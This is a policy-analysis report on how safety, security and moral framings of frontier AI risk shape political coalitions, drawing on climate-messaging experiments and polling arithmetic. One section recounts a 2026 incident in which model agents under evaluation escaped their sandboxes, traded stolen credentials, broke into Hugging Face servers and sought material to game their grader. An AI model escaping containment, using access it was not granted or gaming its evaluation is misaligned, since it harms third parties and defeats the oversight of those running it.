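# How framing AI risk as safety, security or morality changes political coalitions

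## What a frame is, and how it can change a coalition

Political framing means presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out and others recede. People who want rules for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) present its dangers in three main ways. Some emphasize safety, and want testing and standards to prevent harm from systems that fail, mislead or escape control. Others emphasize national security, and want the state's security institutions to counter threats from hostile people or rival states. Still others emphasize morality, and appeal to human dignity, justice and the protection of children. Each frame may win some supporters for a law and lose others.

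Campaigners and pollsters often fail to distinguish between which message an audience likes best, which message changes its mind, and which coalition then forms. Voters may like a message because it repeats what they already believe. A message that does change minds may still leave the coalition unchanged if it persuades only people in a party that was going to vote for the law anyway.

### Two kinds of frame

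In this report, a frame is a way of presenting an issue that stresses some considerations over others and so suggests what the problem is and who should act. Scholars have other definitions, at least seven by one count, and they cover rather different things. The title of Brugman's encyclopedia entry, *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, gives a useful division.

Emphasis frames stress different considerations of the same issue. Druckman (2001) gives the example of a Ku Klux Klan rally, which one speaker may present as a question of free speech and another as one of public safety. Neither speaker is lying or contradicting the other, but a listener's opinion can depend on which consideration is uppermost in their mind at the time. The effect can be very large. When Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) asked people whether they would allow a hate group to hold a rally, 85% said yes if the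 question opened with the importance of free speech, and 45% said yes if it opened with the risk of violence.

Equivalence frames put the same fact in different words. Druckman's example is a choice between policies against a disease, worded as lives saved or as lives lost. In the classic version, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981), the disease threatens 600 people. Some participants chose between a programme that would certainly save 200 people and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone, and 72% chose the certain programme. Other participants read that 400 people would die under the certain programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22% chose it. An AI equivalent would be to describe an estimate as a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe or a nine-in-ten chance of avoiding one.

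The safety, security and moral frames are all emphasis frames. This makes them more interesting politically but harder to study, because a speech about Chinese hackers differs from one about human dignity in much more than wording.

### The Hugging Face incident, told three ways

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. One of the tests, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The models worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) without direct internet access, and had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products.

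The fullest company account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents, meaning copies of a model at work on a task, got out through a program for installing software packages, which had internet access. They also used that program as a message board to trade methods and stolen credentials. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. On July 10 one agent found login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, exposed on the public internet. Within days agents were running their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, looking for material to help them pass the test. They gained nothing by it. Most already had the answer they needed and wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had got it.

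Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public on July 16, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own models. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. On July 28, OpenAI (2026) added that the agents had also got into four accounts on four other services. No human had directed any of this, though as early as late May an OpenAI team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet.

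Two of the first headlines about the incident were accurate but emphasized different things. On July 21, OpenAI announced that it was working with Hugging Face to "address security incident during model evaluation". The headline of *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026), published the same day, mentioned the escape, the hacking and the cheating.

Politicians mostly reached for the safety frame. Two days after the announcement Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. In Rep. Ted Lieu's office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the danger is a system that "went rogue", and the gap in the law is that no developer has to keep a working way to intervene. The bill would make developers of the most powerful systems able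 to throttle, suspend or shut them down. It would also require them to report incidents, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. (The announcement blames a model called GPT-5.6 Sol, which did take part, but OpenAI later attributed the main break-in to the research model.)

People who use the safety frame can still disagree about who is to blame. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI about how rigorously it secures and monitors its tests (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). In a sharper oversight letter, Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted Congress to look into "potential negligence" and OpenAI's culpability, and to put federal guardrails in place (Rep. Casar's office, 2026).

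The security frame fits this incident less well, because no hostile person or foreign state took part. Speakers who use it have to talk about what someone could do next, or who might profit. Five Democratic senators took the second approach in early August. They complained that the Trump administration had been too passive about the Hugging Face hack, but thought it had overstepped when the Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals' access to two models from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI (CyberScoop, 2026). They warned that such erratic handling could help Chinese alternatives gain acceptance and so create new security risks. In their letter, published by Sen. Warner's office (2026), they asked for clarity about the standards by which the government deems a frontier model a national security risk. Political scientists use the term securitization for the process by which people come to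 accept an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. The senators also spoke of security, but they asked for ordinary, predictable procedure, which is closer to the reverse.

Two Catholic news reports illustrate the moral frame. Christian (2026), in *Security issues show AI needs greater human oversight, say Catholic experts*, quoted Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose firm builds an AI system trained on Church teaching. Sanders said the Church offers "the refusal to let responsibility be transferred onto the tool," rather than a technical control. On this view, talk of a rogue model is part of the problem because it lets the people who built and ran the model avoid responsibility. In OSV News' *OpenAI rogue incident a call to do more as future threats loom*, an ethicist named Green doubted that the model had turned against human values, "because it was never aligned" with them. Green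 saw a role for the faithful in shaping the technology and pointed to Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI and human dignity. For some listeners, such language may engage a moral conviction, which is an attitude that does not change when costs and benefits do.

| | Safety frame | Security frame | Moral frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | Systems that fail, mislead or escape control | Attack, or loss of advantage to a rival | Wrongs to people: lost dignity, injustice, harm to children |
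| Culprit | A careless developer, or a market without standards | Hostile people and rival states | Those who profit from a wrong or disown responsibility for it |
| Remedy | Testing, incident reports, the means to shut a system down | Export controls, secure laboratories, stronger defences | Human accountability, and limits on what anyone may build or sell |
| Responsible institution | Regulators and standards bodies | Defence, intelligence and homeland security agencies | Legislatures and courts, with churches, families and the public pressing them |
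| The Hugging Face incident | Weak containment and late detection | A preview of what an enemy could do with the same abilities | People answerable for what their tool did |

In practice, speakers mix these frames. The Kill Switch Act is a safety measure that gives the shutdown power to a homeland security official, and its supporters back it for different reasons. Moran called it "stewardship", a word with religious overtones. Hamza Chaudhry of FLI (the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk) called shutdown powers a national security necessity. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that good brakes would let American AI go faster. So a coalition behind a bill need not share a frame, and the bill's text is poor evidence of which frame persuaded its supporters.

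### New facts and party cues

Because emphasis frames carry content, people easily mistake the effect of a new fact for the effect of a frame. Something like this problem arose in the summer of 2026, when the research firm Engagious held two rounds of dial tests with conservative and liberal focus groups. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen. In late July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophic risks because the AI company leaders Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says the future dangers no longer sounded like scaremongering.

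Most participants had never heard of the incident, and learning about it could reasonably change their opinions however the story was told. The result therefore doesn't establish that a concrete safety frame beats an appeal to authority. The new script also acknowledged that the subject sounded like Hollywood, and it called AI "dehumanizing" where the earlier version had said that AI makes people dumber. Focus groups are better for finding out that an example works than for finding out why. To isolate the frame, an experimenter would give everyone the same facts about the break-in and vary only whether the text then stressed failed containment, foreign attackers or human responsibility.

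Party cues cause a similar muddle. A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders that tells its supporters which side of an issue is theirs. It can work without any argument at all. In September, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a Senate subcommittee under Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, opened an investigation of OpenAI over the break-in. Hawley's letter to the company cited three Anthropic researchers who put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. A Republican voter who hears about this letter gets a safety frame in its most drastic form, and also learns that a well-known Republican takes it seriously. If the voter then comes round to regulation, either could be the cause. Experimenters can separate them by keeping the words constant and changing the party of the speaker. (One senator is of course a weaker cue than a president or a whole party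 leadership.)

### The arithmetic of a coalition

Suppose that an electorate is 45% Democrats, 45% Republicans and 10% independents, and that 70%, 50% and 58% of them respectively support some rule on frontier AI. Overall support is each group's support weighted by its size:

0.45 × 70 + 0.45 × 50 + 0.10 × 58 = 59.8%

The partisan gap, the difference in support between the two parties' supporters, is 20 percentage points. Three campaigns, A, B and C, each try a different frame. The numbers are invented, and the letters do not stand for safety, security and morality.

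| | Democrats | Republicans | Independents | Overall | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No frame | 70% | 50% | 58% | 59.8% | 20 |
| Frame A | 80% | 50% | 62% | 64.7% | 30 |
| Frame B | 72% | 56% | 62% | 63.8% | 16 |
| Frame C | 64% | 58% | 58% | 60.7% | 6 |

Frame A raises average support most, by 4.9 points, but widens the partisan gap by 10. No Republican becomes less supportive under Frame A, so a wider gap doesn't prove that anyone has turned against the rule. Frame B raises average support by 0.9 points less than Frame A and narrows the gap. Campaigners hope for roughly this result from moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy in terms of values that its usual opponents hold.

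Frame C increases support among Republicans but reduces it among Democrats. The Democratic response is an example of backfire, in which a message moves its audience away from the position it argues for. The Republican gains equal 3.6% of the whole electorate and the Democratic losses 2.7%, so overall support rises by 0.9 points while at least 6.3% of voters change sides.

Overall support and the partisan gap can change independently, because the first depends on a weighted sum of each group's shift and the second on the difference between the two parties' shifts. If a frame shifts Democrats by *d* points, Republicans by *r* and independents by *i*, overall support changes by 0.45(*d* + *r*) + 0.10*i*, and the gap changes by *d* − *r*.

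Frame B can win more votes in a legislature than Frame A, even though A is more popular with the public, because members answer to their own voters. Take a Senate with 50 members from each party, and suppose that senators back a rule only if at least 55% of their own party's voters want it. With no frame, the 50 Democrats vote yes and the 50 Republicans vote no. Frame A raises national support by almost five points but adds no votes in the Senate, so the rule is still ten short of the 60 normally needed to end debate on a bill. Under Frame B, Republican support is 56%, and both parties vote yes. If senators required 57% instead, only Frame C would win enough votes.

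The 55% line is crude because states differ, and senators also listen to donors, party leaders and the loudest people in their states. If one party has the votes to pass the law alone, Frame A might well be the better choice, at least until the other party wins a majority and repeals the law. Frame C could weaken the coalition more than the table shows if the Democrats it drives away are the ones who were doing the campaigning.

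Gaps are also harder to measure than averages. If a pollster interviews 1,000 people without a frame and another 1,000 with one, chance can move the estimated change in overall support by about 4 points either way. It can move the estimated change in the gap by about 9 points, because that estimate compares four groups of about 450 people each. An experiment of that size, which is respectable for the field, would probably miss the narrowing of the gap under Frame B. It would detect the 14-point narrowing under Frame C if researchers measured the gap, but if they measured only average support, Frame C would appear to have no effect.

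A frame can also change an issue's salience, which is how important people think it is compared with other issues. The table would not show this, because every percentage could stay the same while AI moved from the bottom of voters' concerns to near the top. Supporters who had never thought about the matter might then begin to write letters and choose candidates by it. The Engagious groups suggest that there may be a good deal of room for this with AI rules. In the first round, participants supported all six policies the firm described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. That left little opinion to change, but many of them may not have cared much about the issue. Higher salience can make opponents more active too, so it does not automatically favour the side that raised it.

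### When opponents answer

Most framing experiments show people one message and ask for their opinion a few minutes later. In politics, people usually hear opposing messages too. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave adults and students different combinations of frames for and against two proposals, a limit on urban growth and a rally by an extremist group. On urban growth, for instance, some participants read about preserving open space, some about the economic costs, and some about both.

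A frame's persuasiveness mattered more than how often people heard it. When people heard strong frames on both sides, the frames tended to cancel out, leaving opinion near where it would have been with no frame. When a weak frame met a strong one from the other side, the weak frame could push attentive people towards the opposing view.

Framing effects also weaken with time. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), the same two researchers spread the competing messages over days or weeks. Most people gave the most weight to the last message they heard, because the effect of the earlier one had largely faded. But people who had thought hard about the first message when they heard it tended to keep the view they had formed. For everyone else, an effect measured in July may be a poor predictor of a vote in October, particularly if the other side advertises in September.

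A fair test of an AI frame therefore needs a strong opposing frame. Engagious included an opposition script that promised longer lives, more food and a growing economy, but participants found most of it unconvincing. Some conservative men in the same groups raised a stronger objection, worrying that if the United States regulates itself, nothing will bind China to do the same. A campaign against regulation built on that worry would target the Republicans whom Frame B had won over. If it took back half of the six points, Republican support would fall to 53%, and the rule would again have 50 votes in the imaginary Senate above.

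## Do messages fitted to an audience's values work? The climate experiments

Moral reframing, or appealing to values that opponents already hold, is the obvious way to look for something like Frame B. Much of the evidence on whether it works comes from research on climate change, an issue that sharply divides Americans by party. *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021) cites a poll in which 83% of Democrats but only 22% of Republicans wanted the president and Congress to give global warming high priority, a gap of 61 points.

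### The argument, premise by premise

Feinberg and Willer (2013), in *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, made the best-known case for moral reframing. They observed that people hold moral views more firmly than other views, react emotionally when those views are challenged, and are more likely to vote on them. If liberals see the environment as a moral matter and conservatives see it as one practical issue among many, liberals will tend to care about it more.

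To test this, the two researchers asked 187 people to read about an ordinary day in a man's life. In one version he recycled his plastic bottle after lunch, in another he threw it in the rubbish, and a third didn't mention the bottle. Liberals rated the man's morality 4.54 on a scale from 1 to 6 if he recycled and 3.59 if he didn't. Among conservatives, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. In a companion survey of 476 students, liberals were also more likely to give moral reasons for their views on the environment, but the correlation was only 0.14, so ideology accounted for about 2% of the variation. The premise seems to be true, but it can't explain much of the gap by itself.

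Feinberg and Willer used moral foundations theory, developed by Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists, to explain why conservatives would not see the environment in moral terms. The theory holds that human morality rests on at least five basic concerns: care for others, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. Care and fairness are usually grouped as "individualising" concerns because they protect the rights and welfare of individuals, and loyalty, authority and purity as "binding" concerns because they hold groups together (Kim, Hammond and Milfont, 2023, *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives' Pro-Environmentalism*). In surveys, liberals endorse the individualising concerns more than conservatives do, and the binding concerns less.

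That finding compares liberals with conservatives, but it doesn't show how conservatives rank their own values. A conservative may care more about purity than a liberal does and still care most about people getting hurt. Advice to appeal to purity with conservatives and care with liberals doesn't account for this possibility.

The next premise is that environmental campaigners mostly use liberal values. Feinberg and Willer had coders rate how much 51 YouTube videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces drew on each of the five concerns, from 0 (not at all) to 6. The videos averaged 3.66 for care and between 2.21 and 2.69 for each of the other four. The opinion pieces averaged 2.47 for care, 2.14 for fairness and 1.24 for purity. These ratings fit the premise, but climate sceptics wrote some of the opinion pieces, so the ratings for those pieces don't describe environmentalists alone.

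If all this is right, conservatives object more to how the case for climate policy is made than to the case itself, and a message about loyalty, authority or purity should persuade them without any change to the policy. That conclusion could be wrong even if every premise is true. Conservatives may dislike climate policy because it involves regulation and taxes, or because their party's leaders oppose it, and new moral language doesn't change either of those things.

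### The first experiments

Feinberg and Willer tested the conclusion on 308 people. One group read an article about the harm people do to the environment and the need to protect it. Another read about how contaminated the environment has become and the need to clean and purify it. The rest read a history of neckties. Everyone then answered questions about the environment, environmental laws and global warming.

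Conservatives who read the purity article scored 0.60 points higher on environmental attitudes than conservatives who read the care article, and 0.39 points higher than those who read about neckties. Liberals scored about the same whichever article they read. After the purity article, the difference between the two sides was no longer statistically significant. The care article didn't change either side's attitudes, and the researchers suggested this was because people had already heard its message. The purity article also disgusted conservatives more than the care article did, and this disgust accounted for part of its effect.

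The result for laws was weaker. Conservatives who read the purity article supported environmental legislation more than those who read the care article, but the difference from those who read the necktie article just missed the usual standard for significance (p = 0.07). The necktie comparison matters more to a campaigner because it tests whether the message is better than saying nothing.

The results for "conservatives" are also estimates for someone barely right of centre. The researchers recruited through Craigslist and got a mostly liberal sample, averaging 3.06 on a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative). They then estimated how someone one standard deviation to the right of that average, at about 4.4, would respond. If the answers followed a bell curve, only 40 or 50 participants placed themselves further right than that, and they were spread over three articles.

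A more basic problem is that the articles differed in more than their values. The purity article had pictures of smog over a city, a person drinking dirty water and a forest full of garbage. The care article showed tree stumps, a dead coral reef and cracked earth. Someone who doesn't care about coral may still object to drinking dirty water, for reasons unrelated to purity as a moral value. The Engagious dial tests had the same problem, because they introduced a new story and a new frame together.

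Wolsko, Ariceaga and Seiden (2016), in *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, tested a patriotic message that combined all three binding values. They asked readers to take pride in an American tradition of civic duty and look after "the land you call home," and added flags and bald eagles. According to OSU-Cascades' *Framing discourse around conservative values shifts climate change attitudes* (2016), the university's own account, conservatives became more favourable to environmental causes and liberals did not noticeably change. Kim and colleagues add that the message narrowed the divide between them on conservation intentions, climate attitudes and donations, compared with a message about care and fairness.

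Wolsko hoped for a way of talking about the environment that included everyone's values. He didn't want campaigners to send each side a different message, and called segmenting people by ideology "the classic move". His experiments did seem to support segmentation, though, since only conservatives responded.

Other early results were more mixed. Kim and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment in which Hurst and Stern used a message that appealed to all five concerns plus economic liberty. Conservatives who read it became more supportive of moving away from fossil fuels, but they showed little sign of intending to change their behavior or wanting to learn more.

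### The trouble with small samples

A meta-analysis by Rode and colleagues pooled the results of 76 American experiments with 76,033 participants. Messages meant to increase belief in climate change or concern about it had an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the population to about the 53rd percentile. Support for policies moved less than belief in climate change did. Neither the type of message nor the party of the audience made a significant difference.

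It seems to be easier to reduce belief than to increase it. Messages that promoted scepticism had an average effect of 0.29 in the other direction, though this average comes from only 14 experiments. When participants heard both sides, the average effect was only 0.01. This fits what Chong and Druckman found about competing frames.

To support moral reframing, an experiment has to show that a message moves conservatives more than liberals. Such a difference between effects, called an interaction, is much harder to measure than a single effect. Suppose *N* people take part in an experiment. Half of them read a message and half don't, and each half is split evenly between the two parties. Let σ be the standard deviation of their answers.

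To estimate the average effect, the researcher compares two groups of *N*/2 people. The standard error, which measures how far chance is likely to throw the estimate off, is

√(σ²/(*N*/2) + σ²/(*N*/2)) = 2σ/√*N*

To estimate the difference between the parties, the researcher has to measure the effect among Republicans, measure it again among Democrats, and subtract one from the other. That involves four groups of *N*/4 people:

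√(4 × σ²/(*N*/4)) = 4σ/√*N*

The standard error of the party difference is twice that of the average effect, which is why the gap was harder to measure than the average in the imaginary poll on AI rules. Standard errors shrink only with the square root of the sample, so halving one takes four times as many people. A party difference as large as the average effect therefore needs four times the sample to detect as reliably. If the difference is half as large, the standard error must be halved again, which takes sixteen times the sample. The statistician Andrew Gelman made this rule well known in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) and defended it in a 2023 post. He thinks half the size of the average effect is a reasonable guess for most interactions, such as this party difference.

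The numbers below are for a typical climate message, which has an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations. The study would compare one message with one control group and have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

| What the researcher wants to detect | True size (standard deviations) | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| The average effect | 0.08 | 4,900 |
| A party difference as large as the average effect | 0.08 | 19,600 |
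| A party difference half as large | 0.04 | 78,400 |

Feinberg and Willer had about 100 people per article. With two groups of that size, the gap between the responses of a typical liberal and a typical conservative had to reach roughly 0.55 standard deviations to be statistically significant, about seven times the average effect in the meta-analysis. They did find a gap that large. But if the true difference was modest, they could have found such a gap only because chance inflated their estimate.

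In a version of this problem that Gelman set students as an exam question, a study has an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, and the interaction (the difference in effect between groups) is half as large. The study has about an 11% chance of detecting the interaction. If researchers ran 1,000 such studies, about 108 would find a significant interaction. Nearly all of these would overstate it by a factor of at least 2.8, and about four would get its direction wrong. Anyone who read only the significant results would think the interaction was large and well established.

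The researchers who write Data Colada, a blog about research methods, note that people often claim an interaction, or a difference in effect between two groups, because the effect is significant in one group and not in the other. That doesn't follow, since the two effects may be nearly the same size even if only one is significant. Feinberg and Willer avoided this error by testing the difference directly. The two kinds of test gave different results in the second study of *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, a later paper by Voelkel and Feinberg on the 2016 presidential candidates. The effects within each group mostly looked as predicted, but the researchers plainly reported that the test of the difference was not significant on two outcomes and only marginal on the third.

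### The replications

Kim and colleagues ran one of the better-controlled tests. They wrote separate messages about loyalty, authority and purity, all with the same opening words and closing advice on recycling, energy and driving. In a pilot study, about two thirds of readers correctly identified the value in each message. They preregistered the main study, publishing their predictions and methods before collecting data. In that study, they gave 705 American adults either one of these messages or an environmental message without the moral language.

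None of the three messages narrowed the divide between liberals and conservatives in what they intended to do or in whether they wanted more information. An experiment of this size could have missed a small effect, but it should have had a good chance of finding one as large as the early studies reported.

The patriotic message did no better. *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) reports a preregistered replication of Wolsko's work. In both of its studies, appeals to conservative values failed to bridge the divide in attitudes or intentions.

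Messages about purity, or sanctity, have done somewhat better. *Moral Framing Effects on Environmental Attitudes* (2025) describes a partial replication of Feinberg and Willer with 699 Turkish speakers. As in the original, a message about sanctity improved conservatives' attitudes to the environment and a message about care did not. But both messages increased donations, so the choice of value mattered less for that outcome. The sanctity message worked best on people who scored low or middling on a measure of open-minded thinking.

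In all these experiments, researchers guessed people's values from their politics. Researchers can instead ask people what they value and match the message to the answer, which should give moral reframing its best chance of working. The two studies that did this had conflicting results. In *Green and Good* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 715 American adults, matching the message to the reader's own values didn't increase support for climate policy. Readers didn't rate matched messages as more effective either, though they did rate mismatched ones as less effective. A campaigner could therefore have used these ratings to decide which messages to avoid, but not to find ones that change minds.

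Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result from three experiments with 3,455 people, reported in *Red, blue, and morally alike*. Across the political spectrum, messages matched to each person's most important value modestly increased concern about climate change, support for climate policy and the belief that action can work. But when the researchers assumed the wrong value, the message backfired among moderates and conservatives.

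The same experiments undermine a central assumption of the older work, because most liberals and most conservatives named the same value, care and compassion, as their most important. The standard advice to talk to conservatives about purity would then be wrong for most of them, and could even put them off. Reinero and colleagues present this as good news for moral reframing, provided that campaigners stop assuming what their audience values. But the result is also awkward for moral reframing, because it implies that campaigners who know only their audience's politics should talk about care, as environmentalists already did.

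It also doesn't fit well with the other evidence, since care messages had no effect on conservatives in Feinberg and Willer's experiment or in the Turkish one. Perhaps the value people rank highest in a questionnaire isn't the one that moves them on a particular issue, or perhaps they have heard the care argument too often. Larger experiments don't settle which explanation is right, but they give better evidence on whether purity messages put conservatives off.

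### Two megastudies

A megastudy is one large experiment that tests many messages on the same outcomes. Researchers can therefore compare the messages, and it is harder for them to publish only the one that worked.

In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) first ran five replication studies of three well-known strategies, with 3,216 participants in all, and found only limited evidence that the strategies worked. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. The journal had accepted the plan in advance, so it couldn't reject the paper for uninteresting results. The original researchers could improve their messages before the test.

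Six of the ten messages significantly affected more than one of the main attitudes, by between 1 and 4 percentage points. The effects varied little by party. A summary of *A registered report megastudy* gives figures for individual messages. The purity message had the largest effect on concern about climate change, at 2.5 points. A message about preserving the American way of life most increased people's intentions to act politically, by 3.7 points. But the message that most increased belief in climate change, by 3.1 points, made no special appeal to conservative values. It described the agreement among scientists and warned people about attempts to cast doubt on this agreement.

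Of 90 tests for a difference between the parties, 12 were significant. If there were no differences, chance would produce four or five significant results, so some of the differences are probably real, but they are hard to detect even with 13,544 people. According to the same summary, the experiment had better than a 99% chance of detecting an average effect of 0.1 standard deviations. By the arithmetic above, an experiment that only just met that standard would have a slightly better than even chance of detecting a party difference of the same size, and about a one-in-five chance of detecting a difference half that size. So the megastudy is good evidence against the large differences in the early studies, where conservatives moved a lot and liberals hardly at all, but it doesn't rule out small ones.

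*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 approaches on 31,324 Americans. It focused more on actions, such as signing petitions, writing to representatives and giving money, than on attitudes. Researchers and campaigners submitted the approaches through an open call. Feinberg and Willer, with Kylie Fuller, submitted one about purity, so that approach had the advantage of being designed by its proponents.

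It was also far more elaborate than a short article. According to Goldwert and Vlasceanu's supplement, participants read about the pure beauty of America's landscapes, then about polluted air in the Great Smoky Mountains, burning sequoias and a geyser that might dry up. They rated their own disgust, considered how sinful it would be to lose such places, and wrote about how Americans were failing to keep them sacred.

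This approach increased financial advocacy, a combination of donating money and promising to move savings out of banks that fund fossil fuels, by 6 percentage points, the largest increase on this outcome. Among Republicans the increase was 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 11, and most other approaches had little effect on them. The increase was about the same among Republicans as among everyone, so there is no sign that moral reframing made the message especially effective with conservatives.

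The best approach overall gave examples of successful climate campaigns and told participants that taking part would make them happier and bring them friends. It did not appeal to conservative values. It raised public advocacy, such as sharing a video or promising to join a march, by 10 points, and political advocacy by 6. It was also the best approach among Democrats for both kinds of advocacy. The purity message came second on these outcomes, but the difference was too small for the researchers to tell which of the two worked better.

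Both megastudies make it hard to believe that purity messages generally put conservatives off, a concern that Reinero and colleagues' findings might have raised. They also suggest why the replications may have failed. Kim and colleagues changed little except the moral vocabulary and found no effect, while the more successful purity messages gave people something new to think about, such as dirty drinking water or a burning sequoia. The content may persuade people, with the moral vocabulary adding little. Neither megastudy can confirm this, because nobody tested the same sequoia message with and without purity language, and Voelkel and colleagues found that their best messages changed several things in people's minds at once.

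So messages about purity or the American way of life can work, but probably not for the reason Feinberg and Willer gave in 2013. If they work equally well on both parties, they affect a coalition differently from Frame B. Suppose such a message raised support for the imaginary AI rule by 2.5 points in every group. Overall support would rise from 59.8% to 62.3%, and the partisan gap would stay at 20 points. Republican support would reach 52.5%, below the 55% that Republican senators required, so the rule would gain no votes.

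A message like this also has advantages. A campaigner can give it to everyone, which is closer to what Wolsko wanted, with less need to guess people's values from their party and less risk of driving away existing supporters. In a closely divided legislature, where a few members could vote either way, 2.5 points might be enough to change the result.

### From attitudes to money

People find it easier to agree with a message than to act on it. In the control group of Goldwert and colleagues' experiment, which saw no message, 65% of participants committed to attending a climate march, but only 22% reported signing up for a climate organization's newsletter and 19% signing a petition. Most of those who committed to the march probably would not have attended.

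This is why both megastudies included a donation, but their donation results conflict. Voelkel and colleagues found that no message increased donations. According to the summary's figures, the scientific consensus message, which increased belief the most, reduced donations by about 4 points, and messages that changed attitudes more were no better at raising money. Goldwert and colleagues found that the purity approach raised donations by about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, more than any other approach.

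The difference may lie in what participants did beforehand. Someone who has just written that Americans are failing to keep their parks sacred may feel foolish refusing to give anything a few minutes later, whereas someone who has only read a short text doesn't face that pressure. If so, the result would be hard to reproduce in an advertisement, where nobody has to write anything. It might carry over better to a public meeting or a doorstep conversation.

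For a campaign about legislation, letters probably matter more than donations. Goldwert and colleagues let participants write to their representatives and delivered the letters. In the control group, 41% wrote one. The most effective approach presented climate change as a threat to the American way of life and conservation as patriotic. It increased the odds of writing by 27%, which would bring the share to about 47%. The result held when the researchers counted only letters in favour of climate action. A fairly similar appeal failed for Voit and colleagues, but Goldwert and colleagues asked people to write about their patriotism, and they measured the average effect rather than whether the appeal closed a gap between the parties.

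A little evidence comes from a real campaign rather than a survey experiment. Good Morning America reported that Matthew Goldberg of Yale and colleagues ran a month of online videos tailored to conservatives in two competitive congressional districts, one in Missouri and one in Georgia. They compared 1,600 survey responses from before and after. According to Scimex's *Clue Republicans in on climate change with the carrot, not stick*, the share of Republicans who accepted that global warming is happening and mostly caused by humans rose by several percentage points. That is encouraging, but people who accept that a problem exists may still not support a law to address it.

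Willer, who helped start this line of research in 2013, also co-led the project behind Voelkel's megastudy. He told Reinhart and Pobis (2026), in *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*, that he would accept a finding that messages matter little and that "we should dedicate our energies someplace else." The team plans field experiments next and will need to find out how long the effects last. Goldwert and colleagues followed up with their participants after two weeks, but only a quarter replied, too few to show whether the effects had lasted.

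## Health frames, security frames and party cues in climate and COVID-19 politics

Moral reframing changes the values a message appeals to. Campaigners can also change the kind of problem it describes, which is closer to choosing between safety, security and morality frames for AI. The closest precedent for comparing these frames is an experiment from December 2010, in which communication researchers tested three descriptions of climate change on a nationally representative sample of 1,127 Americans.

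### Climate change as a health or security problem

Each participant read one of three news articles, each about 610 words long. The articles described climate change as a danger to ecosystems, public health or US national security. All three had the same structure, and each described the benefits of action within its own frame.

The researchers divided participants into six segments by their existing views, ranging from the Alarmed (16%) through the Concerned (21%), Cautious (22%), Disengaged (10%) and Doubtful (17%) to the Dismissive (14%), who reject the reality of climate change. Participants clicked on every sentence that made them hopeful and every sentence that made them angry.

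The health article produced the most hope overall and the least anger. It gave the Cautious, the Disengaged and even the Dismissive more hope than either of the other articles. The security article produced the least hope and the most anger, and it angered the Doubtful and the Dismissive in particular. Both segments lean conservative, so advocates of a security frame had hoped to win them over.

Two sentences annoyed these readers most: one about a Pentagon review that had called global warming a "key issue" for national security, and one that described efforts to limit warming as a "win-win" for the climate and for security. The researchers suspected that these readers saw an attempt to link an issue they dismissed to one they cared about, or didn't believe the claim.

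This is a useful warning for anyone who expects a general's endorsement to make conservatives like a policy. It is weaker evidence about coalitions, because clicking on a sentence isn't the same as opposing a law. The Alarmed, who strongly support climate action, also found the security article the most infuriating, and each article had only about 54 Dismissive readers. The most popular sentence in the health article, which gave 57% of its readers hope, was about redesigning towns so that people could walk and cycle more safely. Those readers may have been responding to that proposal rather than to the health frame.

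### How often do messages backfire?

Hart and Nisbet (2012), in *Boomerang Effects in Science Communication*, reported that a message framing climate change as a health threat reduced support for climate policy among some readers. They recruited 240 adults at shopping malls in rural upstate New York. Two thirds read a news story about how climate change could expose farmers and other outdoor workers to diseases such as West Nile virus, and the rest read no story. The story included photographs and names of eight farmers. Some readers learned that the farmers lived nearby, while others saw the same photographs but read that the farmers lived in Georgia or France.

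On average, neither version of the story changed support for regulating and taxing greenhouse gas emissions, but the story widened the partisan gap. Democrats became more supportive, especially after reading about distant farmers. Republicans became less supportive after reading about distant farmers and hardly changed their views after reading about local ones.

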